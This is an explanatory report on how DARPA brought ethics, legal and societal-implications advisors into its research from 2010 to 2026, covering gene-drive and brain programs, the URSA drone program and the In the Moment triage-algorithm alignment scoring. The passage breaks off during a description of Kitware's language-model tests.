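# DARPA's Ethical, Legal and Societal Implications (ELSI) work in military AI research

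## How ethics advice entered DARPA's research, 2010 to 2018

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies, universities and laboratories to do high-risk research for the US military. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology, and DARPA also uses the term for the work of examining them. Experts in ethics, law, medicine, policy and military practice advise the people who run DARPA's programs but do not make decisions about the programs. The practice developed in biology and brain research during the 2010s, and DARPA then extended it to artificial intelligence and autonomous machines.

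### How a DARPA program runs

DARPA was founded in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It had about 100 program managers and a budget of $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, and most of the money goes to outside researchers, whom it calls performers. Industry did 62 percent of the work in fiscal 2020 and universities 18 percent.

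A DARPA program manager designs a program, sets its milestones before it starts, describes it in a public document called a broad agency announcement, and chooses which proposals to fund. Peer review is optional. Continued funding depends on progress against the milestones. The head of the technical office and the director of DARPA must agree before a project starts or ends, but the manager has far more say than a counterpart at the National Science Foundation would. An ethics advisor therefore has mainly one person to persuade, and that person can change a program quickly. Managers generally stay three to five years, so about a quarter of the people an advisor needs to persuade leave each year.

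Every DARPA program has to answer eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. In the current version, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the questions are what the researchers are trying to do (in plain words), how it is done today, what is new in the approach, who cares and what difference success would make, what the risks are, what it will cost, how long it will take, and which midterm and final "exams" will show success. None of them explicitly mentions ethics, law or misuse. A manager can consider these under "risks" or "difference", but can just as easily take "risks" to mean the risk that the project won't work. The health research agency ARPA-H (2024) kept all eight questions and added two, on equitable access and on how a program might be misperceived or misused.

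Under older kinds of review, a program that does not experiment on people and has not yet produced a weapon can go ahead without anyone having to consider its effects on the public. Institutional review boards must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it begins, but their role is to protect the people in the study. The Department of Defense checks new weapons against the law of armed conflict early in their acquisition. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering's *Mechanisms for Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues* (2014) points out that this check covers a weapon's normal or expected use, does not require reviewers to foresee every misuse, and does not apply to research and development.

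That gap had already hurt two DARPA projects. The Total Information Awareness program was meant to find foreign terrorists by mining a very large database. Congress restricted its funds in 2003, after some members and the American Civil Liberties Union attacked it as an invasion of Americans' privacy. The other project, the Policy Analysis Market, would have forecast political events by letting people trade on them. Critics objected that it might give someone a reason to commit terrorism, and the project ended before anyone had properly explored the method.

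### The 2010 request and the framework that came of it

The term ELSI comes from civilian genetics. When James Watson was appointed to head genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in October 1988, he said the project should spend "real money" on the social problems of genetic knowledge. This became a formal program by 1990, with 3 percent of the genome budget and later 5 percent of NIH's share (Hanna 1995). Some scientists saw it as a tax they had to pay to keep politicians content. Thomas Murray, who sat on the program's working group, warned in 1992 that experts like himself lacked "the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done". The genome program mainly gave grants to scholars for independent research, whereas DARPA used the same name for advice to managers about their own programs.

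In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, the private body that advises the US government on science, for a framework to help officials and researchers think through ethical, legal and societal issues in military research. DARPA paid for the study. An 18-member committee led by William Ballhaus, who had retired from the Aerospace Corporation, and Jean-Lou Chameau of the California Institute of Technology released its report in December 2013 and the final version in 2014. The report dealt with technology cheap enough for poorer states, armed groups and even individuals to obtain.

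The framework is an organized list of questions, which the National Academies condense in their official brief, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*. The first part covers the groups a technology may affect: those involved in the research, its users, adversaries, police and civilian users, military organizations, noncombatants and other nations. One question is whether adversaries will follow if the United States builds the technology. The second part covers themes common to these groups, such as the difference between a small experiment and mass deployment, unplanned military uses, and how to review secret work. The committee wrote the questions for technology in general, but several fit AI closely, including whether an application would hand too much responsibility to nonhuman systems, who decides how safe is safe enough, and how well a machine must perform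 before it takes over a job from people.

The committee did not expect such a list to catch everything. Forecasts of technology are usually wrong, and *Going Beyond Initial A Priori Analysis* (2014), from the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, gives military examples of the surprises that follow. An Air Force scientist argued that the Active Denial System, a microwave beam that causes a burning pain and makes people flee, might have spared lives in a crowd that US soldiers fired on in Iraq. The Pentagon still declined to deploy it as late as December 2006, apparently in part because the public might see it as an instrument of torture. The committee recommended consulting widely and planning for changes of course.

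The committee also surveyed ways to provide ethics advice, from informal consultation to binding regulation, and identified a trade-off that recurs throughout DARPA's later work. Advisors inside a research program know the technical details and can influence them, but they often lack money and the freedom to set their own agenda, and the program may co-opt them. Outside advisors keep their independence but find it harder to be useful. The committee offered the Food and Drug Administration as a partial model. Its reviewers handle confidential data under time pressure, at a cost of about $1 million per new drug, or roughly 0.1 percent of what a company invests in an approved product. However, drug reviewers may be barred from considering unapproved uses of a medicine, while reviewers of military research would often have to consider the equivalent uses of a technology.

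The committee took as a premise that developing weapons can be ethical, and wrote that any process must "maintain control" over input from people who reject the premise or will not set it aside. On these terms, an ELSI advisor can object to a particular weapon, but someone who objects to all weapons research would have their input controlled, if they were heard at all.

The recommendations themselves, in the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering's *Findings and Recommendations* (2014), ask a good deal of an agency's leaders:

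- They should declare publicly that they care about these issues, repeat it from time to time, and name a point of accountability. The committee had in mind the engineers in high-risk industries who answer both to their project's boss and to a separate chief of engineering, and who can go over the project's head.
- The agency should screen every proposed project, secret ones included, and look harder at those that raise concerns.
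- It should keep checking all projects as they proceed, engage the public where needed, and review the process itself.
- It should train program managers and bring in outside experts.

In the committee's worked example, applicants answer an ELSI question in their proposals, one staff member sorts the answers, and a small panel reviews the difficult cases. The panel may recommend changes, recommend against funding, or refer the matter to more senior officials. The committee wanted a "light footprint" and thought the sorting would rarely if ever be a full-time job for one person. It appealed partly to the agency's self-interest, writing that ethical problems are more than public relations problems, but "they also definitely are public relations problems". It also recognized that outside advisors might go easy on an agency for fear of being dropped.

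### What DARPA took up

DARPA had started some of this before the report appeared. It had appointed a privacy ombudsman and set up an independent panel of privacy scholars, which met with the agency in February 2011. It had also posted principles online in which it promised to examine the effect of its research on privacy, but the web page was gone by the time the report was published. It also had an advisory committee for Living Foundries, a synthetic biology program, which began in 2012 with a day of orientation for DARPA officials.

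According to the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, the Living Foundries advisors helped shape broad agency announcements, read all incoming proposals, followed the research and considered how to publish results. They could discuss their work with anyone inside or outside DARPA. But their feedback was to reach the director through the program manager, and there was no set procedure for handling a serious problem. An advisor who thought the manager was making a bad mistake would have had to send that opinion through the manager. The committee's separate line of accountability would have fixed this.

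After the 2014 report, Steven Walker, then DARPA's deputy director, attended a two-day workshop at the University of Notre Dame on how to put it into practice, according to an opinion piece in InsideSources. By January 2018 DARPA had told congressional researchers that it had an ELSI strategy "informed by" the report. The strategy applied while managers were designing programs and throughout a program's life. DARPA had reviewed it with three outside experts in the summer of 2017, when Walker was running the agency. This is fair evidence that DARPA followed the report's recommendations for early review, monitoring and periodic review of the process. DARPA also makes the recommended public commitment today, describing its leaders and staff in *Structured for innovation* as "deeply committed" to responsible development. The evidence is weakest for the recommendation to name an accountable person.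 The privacy ombudsman covered one issue, and DARPA's account to Congress mentions no official with the same duty for ELSI as a whole.

### Gene drives and brain implants

Biology was a natural place to start because DARPA was spending heavily on it. Its spending on synthetic biology rose from nothing in 2010 to more than $100 million in 2014, according to an analysis cited in Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*.

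The fullest early example is Safe Genes, which the agency announced on September 7, 2016. The program dealt with controlling gene editing, including gene drives. A gene drive passes an edited trait to almost all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, so the trait can spread through a wild population such as malaria mosquitoes. DARPA's *Setting a Safe Course for Gene Editing Research* (2016) argued that existing safeguards, such as physical containment, moratoria and regulation, did not suit a technology that is meant to be released into the environment and that people outside normal institutions can obtain.

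On July 19, 2017, DARPA named seven teams for its Safe Genes program and said it would spend $65 million over four years. According to DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017), independent experts would advise the agency and its researchers on the law, ethics and environmental effects of the work, on how to innovate responsibly, and on dual use, meaning that the same research can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. The teams would talk to regulators, and in some cases to communities considering the technology, and might run extra experiments to address their concerns. They would not release any organisms into the environment. Renee Wegrzyn, the program manager, hoped the arrangement would guide later research.

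It is hard to tell how much the advice changed the research. Two years later, four of the seven teams went on to a second phase. DARPA's *Safe Genes Tool Kit Takes Shape* (2019) describes their laboratory results in detail but gives no example of a team changing an experiment because an advisor or regulator had asked it to.

Safe Genes did produce a code of ethics. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, wrote it with 17 colleagues from one of the funded projects (Annas, Beisel and colleagues, *A Code of Ethics for Gene Drive Research*, 2021). They compared the values that national panels had proposed, surveyed their own team in June 2017, and then debated the matter in monthly discussions. The team ranked responsible science first, followed by environmental impact and community engagement. Scientists who adopt the code promise, among other things, to refuse research with a high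 probability of aiding biological warfare, to keep assessing risks before and after any release, and to begin public discussion as early as is reasonably practical, especially with the people most directly affected.

For the rest of DARPA's work, the reasoning behind the code matters more than its wording. Research ethics has mostly relied on the informed consent of each subject. A released gene drive changes the environment for everyone nearby, and they cannot each consent to it individually, so Annas and colleagues replaced individual consent with community consultation or agreement. They conceded that the code is vague and hoped that cases would make it more specific. The code is a serious attempt at self-regulation with the usual weakness, since it is voluntary and several of its authors had filed for patents on gene-editing technologies.

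Less is publicly known about the brain-technology programs. In 2013 DARPA started several as part of President Obama's BRAIN Initiative, including work on implants that might restore lost function or improve training and performance. The presidential bioethics commission then urged funders to build ethics into neuroscience "early and explicitly", as the Society for Neuroscience reported in *Presidential Commission Releases Study of Bioethical Issues Related to BRAIN Initiative* (2014). DARPA required its neuroscience program managers to consult an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project. The Congressional Research Service describes this rule as DARPA's response to the commission, but its source is the commission's own May 2014 report, so the rule was probably already in place when that report came out.

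The panel's membership is mostly unclear. The Org, an online staff directory and a weak source, lists the neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger as a member. The briefing for Congress names no members, and it does not mention the panel having a vote or describe any study that its advice changed. The program manager and the two officials above kept the power to choose and end projects. The panel could raise questions, such as how a soldier with enhanced senses would return to civilian life, but the manager did not have to act on them.

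### What Congress heard

In January 2018 emails to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), DARPA said its strategy was working, citing in part "positive feedback" from the ELSI community. This is weak evidence, because the people giving the feedback belong to the field DARPA draws its advisors from, and approval of a process does not show that the process changed anything. CRS still relied on the emails in its August 2021 update, but it did not endorse the claim. It noted that critics thought DARPA's moral scrutiny inadequate and suggested that Congress might look into the matter itself.

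Insect Allies was a DARPA program to protect crops by using insects to carry gene-altering viruses to plants in the field. In October 2018, a group of scientists and lawyers wrote in the journal *Science* that the agricultural benefits looked doubtful and that simplified versions of the work could yield a weapon against almost any crop. They added that other countries might see the program as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Blake Bextine, the program manager, replied that the aim was to defend the food supply, that the work would end with demonstrations in secure greenhouses, and that regulatory approval had been part of the plan from the beginning. His reply addressed the risk of accidents well, but did much less to address the critics' main concern, which was what others could do with the knowledge and what they would suspect about the program. A check on purposes and perceptions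 at the design stage is meant to deal with such objections, but if DARPA made one here, it did not settle the matter.

### From biology to software

DARPA's biologists could rely on regulators and review boards as well as their ELSI advisors. DARPA's *Safe Genes* describes talks with regulators as a supplement to the boards that already oversaw animal use and biological containment. A brain implant trial needs consent from its patients and approval from a review board. Much military software is developed without human subjects, so no review board has to examine it, and the legal check on weapons comes only at acquisition. A team writing a targeting algorithm also has no equivalent of the drug regulator to tell it years in advance what evidence it will need.

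Gene drives are still a better precedent for AI than this suggests, because their harms would also fall on whole communities, and individual consent was no help there either. But the affected communities are harder to reach in military AI. Safe Genes teams could talk to communities that were considering the technology and might benefit from it. The people whom a military algorithm might misjudge are often foreign civilians in a war that has not started. The 2014 framework includes noncombatants and other nations among those affected, but it is hard to see how a program manager would consult them. Safe Genes could also promise that nothing would leave the laboratory, a limit that is easy to state and fairly easy to check, while software has no such natural boundary.

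The procedure of bringing in outside experts, meeting early and working through a list of questions transfers fairly easily from biology to software. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) presents Safe Genes alongside URSA, a program on detecting hostile intent in cities that had its own ELSI working group. DARPA has since added an agency-wide ELSI Visiting Scholar. But advisors on a software program have fewer outside rules to cite when a manager disagrees with them, so their influence depends more on whether the manager wants to listen.

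## Advisors in the URSA drone program and the agency-wide process that followed, 2018 to 2026

Lt. Col. Philip Root, who managed a DARPA drone program called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), wanted to listen to ethicists. He met with them before he had any engineers under contract.

Soldiers patrolling a city on foot have to work out which people around them are dangerous, and they often find out at close range. DARPA's program summary, *URSA*, describes autonomous machines that would detect and identify hostile people before troops met them. Root wanted to do what a traffic checkpoint does without setting one up. Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (March 2019) reports his description of how this would work. A drone that spots an unknown person flies in and delivers a warning or an instruction such as "turn north". It records the person's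 response and may try again several times, then sends the responses, with video and location, to a human who judges whether the person is a threat. Root hoped this would give people not involved in the fighting time to get out of the way, and spare everyone a sudden encounter.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was one of the advisors. He was surprised that DARPA had picked URSA for ELSI advice, because a supervised system didn't seem to raise many hard ethical questions. But he thought it mattered how the machine presented information to people. He was comfortable with automation that reports facts, but less so with automation that makes judgments.

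That distinction is hard to maintain in URSA. It is a fact that a man did not turn north, but DARPA wanted the system to pick out "the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people". Someone may not obey a drone because they are deaf, frightened or unable to understand the language. Root said the drones would act more independently while suspicion was low and bring in a human as it rose. The human therefore makes the final decision, but only after the machine has singled someone out and presumably estimated how suspicious they are.

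Root told Defense One it was "the first time we've considered this program approach", and that ethics might previously have come up at the end. DARPA's biology and neuroscience programs had already brought in advisors early, so this was not true of the whole agency. Root may have meant only his own office, the Tactical Technology Office, for which the claim is more plausible. That office develops vehicles, aircraft and other military platforms.

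### What the advisors asked for

A team of philosophers, lawyers, military experts and analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, examined URSA's components from the beginning. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams 2020), written by two of the team's members, explains how a legal rule becomes an engineering requirement. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A machine that cannot determine someone's status must therefore check with its operator before it does anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. The operator needs time to review the machine's conclusion, so the designers have to allow for that delay from the start, or they may build a system that works too fast for anyone to check.

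Daniels and Williams also wanted systems to be explainable, meaning that developers could say in plain words what a system will do in the field, which technologies it depends on, and what its technical, legal and ethical risks are. This is simpler than tracing the inner workings of a neural network. They wanted developers to keep a written record devoted to these concerns, listing possible points of failure and gaps in the research, much as developers already document technical risks. They thought walking through a mission step by step would help developers find the points where control passes between human and machine.

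They found that researchers knew too little about how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images, a task central to URSA. Because suitable data did not exist, developers often had to rely on veterans' recollections of combat to describe the places where a system would operate. Review by an operator helps less if the operator and the system both rely on the same poor information about how civilians behave.

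Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wrote in her April 2024 essay *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* that URSA's working group asked for a more explainable and transparent system, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias the operator. By her account, the engineers regarded much of this as good engineering. They changed the design to give operators more information and more options, which reduced the risk of certain accidents.

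### An experiment that DARPA abandoned

DARPA had also planned to test whether the advice was useful. In a podcast interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), Crootof described serving on the working group of a program she did not name, but her description closely matches her account of URSA. She said DARPA meant to incorporate the group's ideas in one of the program's two tracks and leave them out of the other, and that the advisors did not know this at the time.

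DARPA dropped the planned comparison because the performers liked the advice and did not want to build the version without it. Crootof added that the performer who adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical goals and go on to the next phase, and that the program stayed on schedule.

This is good evidence that engineers found the advice useful, but weak evidence that it caused the success. DARPA had no comparison group after it gave up the second track, and a capable team may be better at both meeting milestones and using suggestions. There were only a few performers, DARPA has published no data, and the account comes from one of the advisors, who was working at DARPA when she gave it. We also can't tell from the technical goals whether URSA would have misjudged fewer civilians.

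The performers' enthusiasm also does not show how they would treat advice that made the system slower, more expensive or less effective. A clearer interface involves no such tradeoff, because it makes a product both better and safer. An ethics advisor matters most when there is a tradeoff, and Crootof does not report what happened to any advice of that kind.

### A post for the whole agency

DARPA moved toward a common process in 2023 by asking outside experts for ideas. Its request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), was dated May 12 and allowed four weeks for replies of up to four pages. It listed eight topics, including ways to assess risk, methods for building technology that meets ethical and legal standards, and the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. DARPA also asked whether existing ELSI methods would carry over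 to new technical fields, and what extra issues arise when civilians or people outside the United States use military technology. The replies would help DARPA plan a possible workshop.

That spring the agency also advertised a one-year post for a scholar who would advise on programs, help shape its ELSI work and do independent research. The post required US citizenship and a security clearance. In the 2023 job notice, *Visiting Scholar*, DARPA wrote that it started about 50 programs a year and that "many" of them raised ELSI questions. A year later, in the *Visiting Scholar* notice for 2025, it wrote that "all" of them did. By then DARPA also had ELSI advisors and an ELSI facilitator, according to the later notice.

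Crootof took up the post in early 2024. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI". Tompkins did not expect her staff to predict everything. She said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) that people who worked on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had foreseen online games but never social media. She wanted programs to produce information that policymakers could use, because without it they tend either to accept a technology entirely or to ban it. DARPA's podcast page *Introducing ELSI* (2024) gives ethical reasons for considering ELSI and a more commercial one, that it can widen the range of uses for a technology.

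### How an ELSI assessment works

Crootof's main product was the ELSI assessment, a recorded conversation that she said was becoming standard for every new program. It takes place while the manager is still designing the program and deciding how to measure success. The exact point varies, because DARPA's six technical offices have their own procedures. The program team meets an advisor, ideally an outside expert in the subject and otherwise the visiting scholar. In her interview with Frazier and colleagues, Crootof described roughly these steps:

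1. The advisor makes sure of understanding the problem and the solutions the team is considering.
2. They discuss what will come up during the program itself. A team that experiments on animals has rules to follow from the first day, and a team developing a medical wearable should think early about what the Food and Drug Administration will require.
3. They assume that the program meets every technical milestone and ask what happens next. Who would deploy the technology, who would use it, and which people or industries would it affect?
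4. They look further ahead, at how the technology might change strategy, what countermeasures others might develop, and what training and supplies it would need.
5. They draw up recommendations. The team may need to talk to DARPA's lawyers or its privacy and security staff, change the program's metrics, or hold a workshop with people the technology would affect.

Changing the metrics is probably the most powerful of these, because performers work toward whatever the manager measures. In Crootof's example, the manager might make a low price one of the metrics for a very beneficial technology, so that more people could eventually afford it.

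Crootof has also published questions that advisors can use. The questions cover a technology's intended and unintended uses, errors, vulnerabilities, foreseeable misuse and how someone might weaponize it. They also cover who would benefit, who would bear the risks, and how those risks compare with the risks of existing technology and of not going ahead.

Her best example is Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP), a program on using magnets to drive a submarine silently. A manager who read "What are the risks?" narrowly would worry that the magnetic field might be too weak or that the electrodes would corrode. One who read it more broadly would assume the drive works and ask how far the field extends, and whether it could set off mines, harm sea life or disturb the migration of fish and birds. Nobody knew the answers, so the program's manager planned research to measure the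 fields and their effects.

The rest of the assessment would go beyond the environment. In the near term, it would consider the navies that operate such submarines and the ships and animals nearby. In the longer term, a quieter submarine might lead rivals to look for new ways of detecting it, or make them more nervous about a surprise attack. Crootof does not say whether anyone at DARPA discussed this. She does say that the manager had identified the environmental issue before she arrived, so PUMP is evidence of the manager's care rather than of the new process's effect.

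### Putting numbers on misuse

The assessment covers how someone might misuse a technology, but Crootof's published questions do not cover how likely that is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had proposed adding estimates of likelihood in its reply to DARPA's request for information, *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023). It recommended consulting widely to identify risks, then estimating for each the probability that an adversary would misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given time, and how much damage would follow. DARPA could use the results to decide whether to proceed, or to fund a defense against the technology first.

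The forecasts could come from a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or program managers. The institute acknowledged that managers have a reason to play down the risks of programs they champion. It cited research in which an hour of training improved people's forecasts by about 14 percent over a year. It also suggested starting with short-term questions so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes while still in the job.

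Numerical probabilities would at least make disagreements visible. A manager who thinks misuse has a 1 percent chance and an advisor who thinks it has a 20 percent chance can both write "low to moderate" and never notice that they disagree. But people who are good at predicting next year's events may not be good at predicting rare disasters 15 years away, which matter most here.

A simpler change would be to add a question about misuse to the Heilmeier Catechism, as ARPA-H did. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0* traces ARPA-H's wording to Jason Matheny, who introduced it as director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

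### Authority, openness and independence

An ELSI advisor has no veto over the program manager, but Crootof says she got further by helping than she would have as "the fun police". When she raised an issue, managers usually either already had a plan for it or started taking notes. She has also written that finding a harmful use "might scuttle a program" or lead the team to pursue a similar goal by other means, but she gives no example of a program that ended this way.

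Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Crootof, asked whether ELSI could ever mean not starting a program. His example was a $78 million DARPA program on more efficient AI chips, which China or Russia might see as a step in an arms race. Crootof replied that the team should weigh what the program would add to work already under way elsewhere, and what would happen if DARPA did not pursue it. This is a reasonable test for AI chips, which private companies are developing anyway, but it will rarely stop a program because someone else is nearly always working on something similar.

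Stanford University has a firmer rule for some of its research grants, withholding the money until researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them, then work through the statement with a faculty panel from several disciplines. Bernstein and colleagues, in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), surveyed researchers after Stanford had applied the review to a large AI grant program for a year. All of them were willing to go through it again, and 58 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent) said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and researchers who want more grants have a reason to answer favorably.

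Still, the Stanford survey asked whether the review changed the research, and DARPA has released nothing comparable. DARPA could also copy the rule fairly easily by having the officials who approve each program withhold approval until the assessment is complete. Crootof described the assessment as standard, but not as a condition of approval.

Outsiders cannot read the assessments either. Crootof spent most of her first six months on programs she could not discuss because DARPA had not yet decided on them. Secrecy makes some sense at that stage, when people need to voice half-formed worries, but less after DARPA has announced a program, when it could publish at least a summary. DARPA also states that managers and performers "actively engage potential end users and the public" while they develop programs. Unless DARPA counts a few invited people as the public, that is hard to reconcile with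 a design stage that staff cannot discuss.

Crootof herself warned against box-ticking, saying the process has failed if people fill in the worksheet and think they have "done" ELSI. She wanted everyone on a program to keep asking the questions, especially when a prototype turns out differently from the plan. One situation she described was a team seeking advice when its program was 95 percent complete. But she also used the term ELSI very broadly. She told the manager of Intrinsic Cognitive Security, a program to protect augmented-reality headsets from attacks that could make the wearer sick, that his was an ELSI program, and he replied that he had never thought of it that way. The work sounds useful, but with a definition this wide, DARPA can point to a great deal of ELSI activity without anyone having questioned what a program is for.

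The advisors' independence is limited because DARPA pays for much of their work. It funded the research behind Daniels and Williams's essay, which recommends more analysis of the kind their team does. Crootof held her DARPA post when she praised the results of URSA, although she wrote in a personal capacity. Both sources are open about this, and insiders learn things that outsiders can't. Crootof kept some freedom to criticize. In the same essay, she argued that accidents will happen however careful the designers are, and that the law should provide compensation for all civilians harmed in war, which it currently does not. Public criticism of a particular DARPA program would be stronger evidence of her independence, but she offers none in the essay or the interview.

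The claim that DARPA hides military aims behind the language of "basic research" is harder to support. Basic research received 15 percent of DARPA's funding in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, against 39 percent for applied research and 44 percent for advanced technology development. DARPA also openly describes URSA as a way to find hostile forces. The concern is stronger at universities, where DARPA offers "fundamental research" awards without restrictions on publication or citizenship. A graduate student can tell from the term that the work is open, but not what the military hopes to do with it.

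### After the first scholar

Crootof expected a successor in January 2025 who would keep some of her ideas and drop others. She regarded DARPA's high turnover as a strength because newcomers bring fresh approaches. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service think the turnover leads to duplicated work because people forget what their predecessors learned. An ELSI scholar who stays for one year leaves sooner than most managers. Written assessments should help preserve what was learned, as should the outside experts Crootof trained to advise on particular programs, if later managers consult them.

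DARPA's public pages do not show who held the post in 2025 or 2026. *Structured for innovation*, which was online in July 2026, still refers to "our ELSI Visiting Scholar" but gives no name. The agency may have kept the post filled, or it may not have updated the page.

There is also little public information about ELSI practice under Stephen Winchell, who became director in May 2025. He had been chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI to find objects in images and video, and later ran an AI and autonomy portfolio at another defense office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Stephen Winchell Named DARPA Director*. His experience could make him more alert to the problems URSA's advisors raised, or more impatient with them. The Pentagon has put speed first since it issued a new AI strategy in January 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review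 by Congress's auditors. This will probably make it harder for advisors to get more time when they ask for it, even though Crootof says her group's advice did not delay its program.

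## In the Moment: matching triage algorithms to trusted people, 2022 to 2026

URSA's designers left the final judgment about a suspicious person to a human operator. In the Moment, which DARPA announced in March 2022, deals with algorithms that would make life-and-death decisions without a human checking each one. Its main example is triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. DARPA gave the program its own ethics and policy team. It also asked researchers to measure how closely a machine's values match a person's, a subject ethicists usually argue about rather than measure.

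### Trust without an answer key

Developers usually test an AI system against answers that experts agree on. In triage, experienced people disagree about the same patients, so an error rate is of little use. DARPA (2022) similarly noted that two seasoned commanders may choose different tactics in the same situation. Alice Leung of RTX's BBN division, one of the contractors, said in ASDNews' *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values* (2023) that the program was about more than getting AI to give the correct answer in controlled conditions.

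DARPA's broad agency announcement for the program, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The idea is that people will delegate more readily to a system that weighs risks and priorities as they do. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Matt Turek, the first program manager, listed risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and values among the traits that might matter.

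DARPA contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose makers decide during training how much risk a car should accept. Rules of engagement and a commander's intent change from one operation to the next, so DARPA wanted algorithms that users could adjust.

### From a medic's choices to a score

Researchers pick the decision-maker attributes they think explain why experts disagree. They then give people scenarios containing "probes". Each probe is designed to reveal an attribute, and most are forced choices between a few options. The researchers use the answers to build a profile of each person. An algorithm set to that profile answers the same kind of probes, and the researchers calculate an alignment score, normally between 0 and 1, that measures how closely its choices match the person's.

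In an example with invented numbers, two soldiers have equally serious wounds, and a medic must choose whom to treat first. One belongs to the medic's own unit and caused the accident by ignoring a safety order. The other is from a different unit and was hurt pulling people out. The attributes are affiliation (favoring one's own unit) and merit (favoring the patient who behaved better). Based on their earlier answers, Medic A scores 0.2 for affiliation and 0.7 for merit, and Medic B scores 0.8 and 0.3. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula measures how far those ratings are from each medic's scores.

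| Option | Affiliation | Merit | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier from the medic's unit first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Treat the rescuer first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The algorithm picks the nearer option. For Medic A, that means treating the rescuer first, and for Medic B, the other soldier. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), from the software company Kitware, uses this approach. The language model only rates the options, and researchers can reuse its ratings for any profile.

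SoarTech, another contractor, calculates the alignment score from the pattern of a person's choices. For example, in ten probes about merit, Medic A might favor the more deserving patient eight times, the algorithm set to her profile seven times, and an unadjusted algorithm twice. SoarTech compares the patterns using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and, on the usual scale, 1 for patterns with no overlap. It equals the unpredictability of the two patterns averaged together, minus the mean unpredictability of the two separate patterns. Here it is about 0.01 for the adjusted algorithm and 0.28 for the other. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.99 and 0.72. SoarTech's actual method fits a smooth curve to each set of answers.

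The last step tests whether this matching affects delegation. In DARPA's suggested experiment, triage professionals read decisions by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm with the attributes switched off, and an experienced human. Without knowing which is which, they choose the one they would rather delegate to. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60 percent of the time in Phase 1. For Phase 2, the announcement gives 85 percent in a table and 80 percent in the text, and Kitware later used 85 percent.

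### The ethics and policy team

According to DARPA (2023), RTX BBN and SoarTech study the attributes, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI evaluates both. The University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had also advised on URSA, provide the ELSI expertise.

The announcement required the ethics and policy team to explain which traits of decision-makers matter under Pentagon policy, help programmers interpret rules of engagement, give ELSI guidance, and hold two outreach events in each phase. The team also had to lead a process called DevEthOps. The name comes from DevOps, the practice of combining software development with day-to-day operation so that problems in use quickly lead to changes in the code. In DevEthOps, each round of changes also includes a check on the legal, moral and ethical implications of design choices. For example, if researchers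 wanted to add an attribute, the team could ask at that point whether a medic may lawfully act on it.

The team's most concrete planned product was a draft certification model, setting out what an algorithm must demonstrate before the military uses it and how to test for it. DARPA insisted on the tests, so the team could not list "performance" as a requirement without recommending a way to measure it.

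DARPA also asked the team to recommend how Pentagon policy could change "to best leverage" the technology, which fits badly with these other tasks. It is hard for advisors to say that nobody should use a technology when their job includes finding ways to use it.

Changes in the research that came from the ELSI team's advice are hard to find, though DARPA presents In the Moment as an example of ELSI built into a program from start to finish. The closest thing to evidence is in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, where Kitware researchers Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe a system for tracking design decisions, based on a framework that connects broad values to things people can observe. URSA's advisors had asked for this sort of record, but Hu and colleagues do not credit the ELSI team with it or mention a decision that it changed.

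### What the language models could do

For Kitware's first tests, cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for a current patient, moral desert (favoring patients who behaved better), and utilitarianism. The researchers described an attribute to a language model and told it to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. They collected five answers under the intended instruction and five under the opposite one, and counted each opposite answer as a vote against the option chosen.

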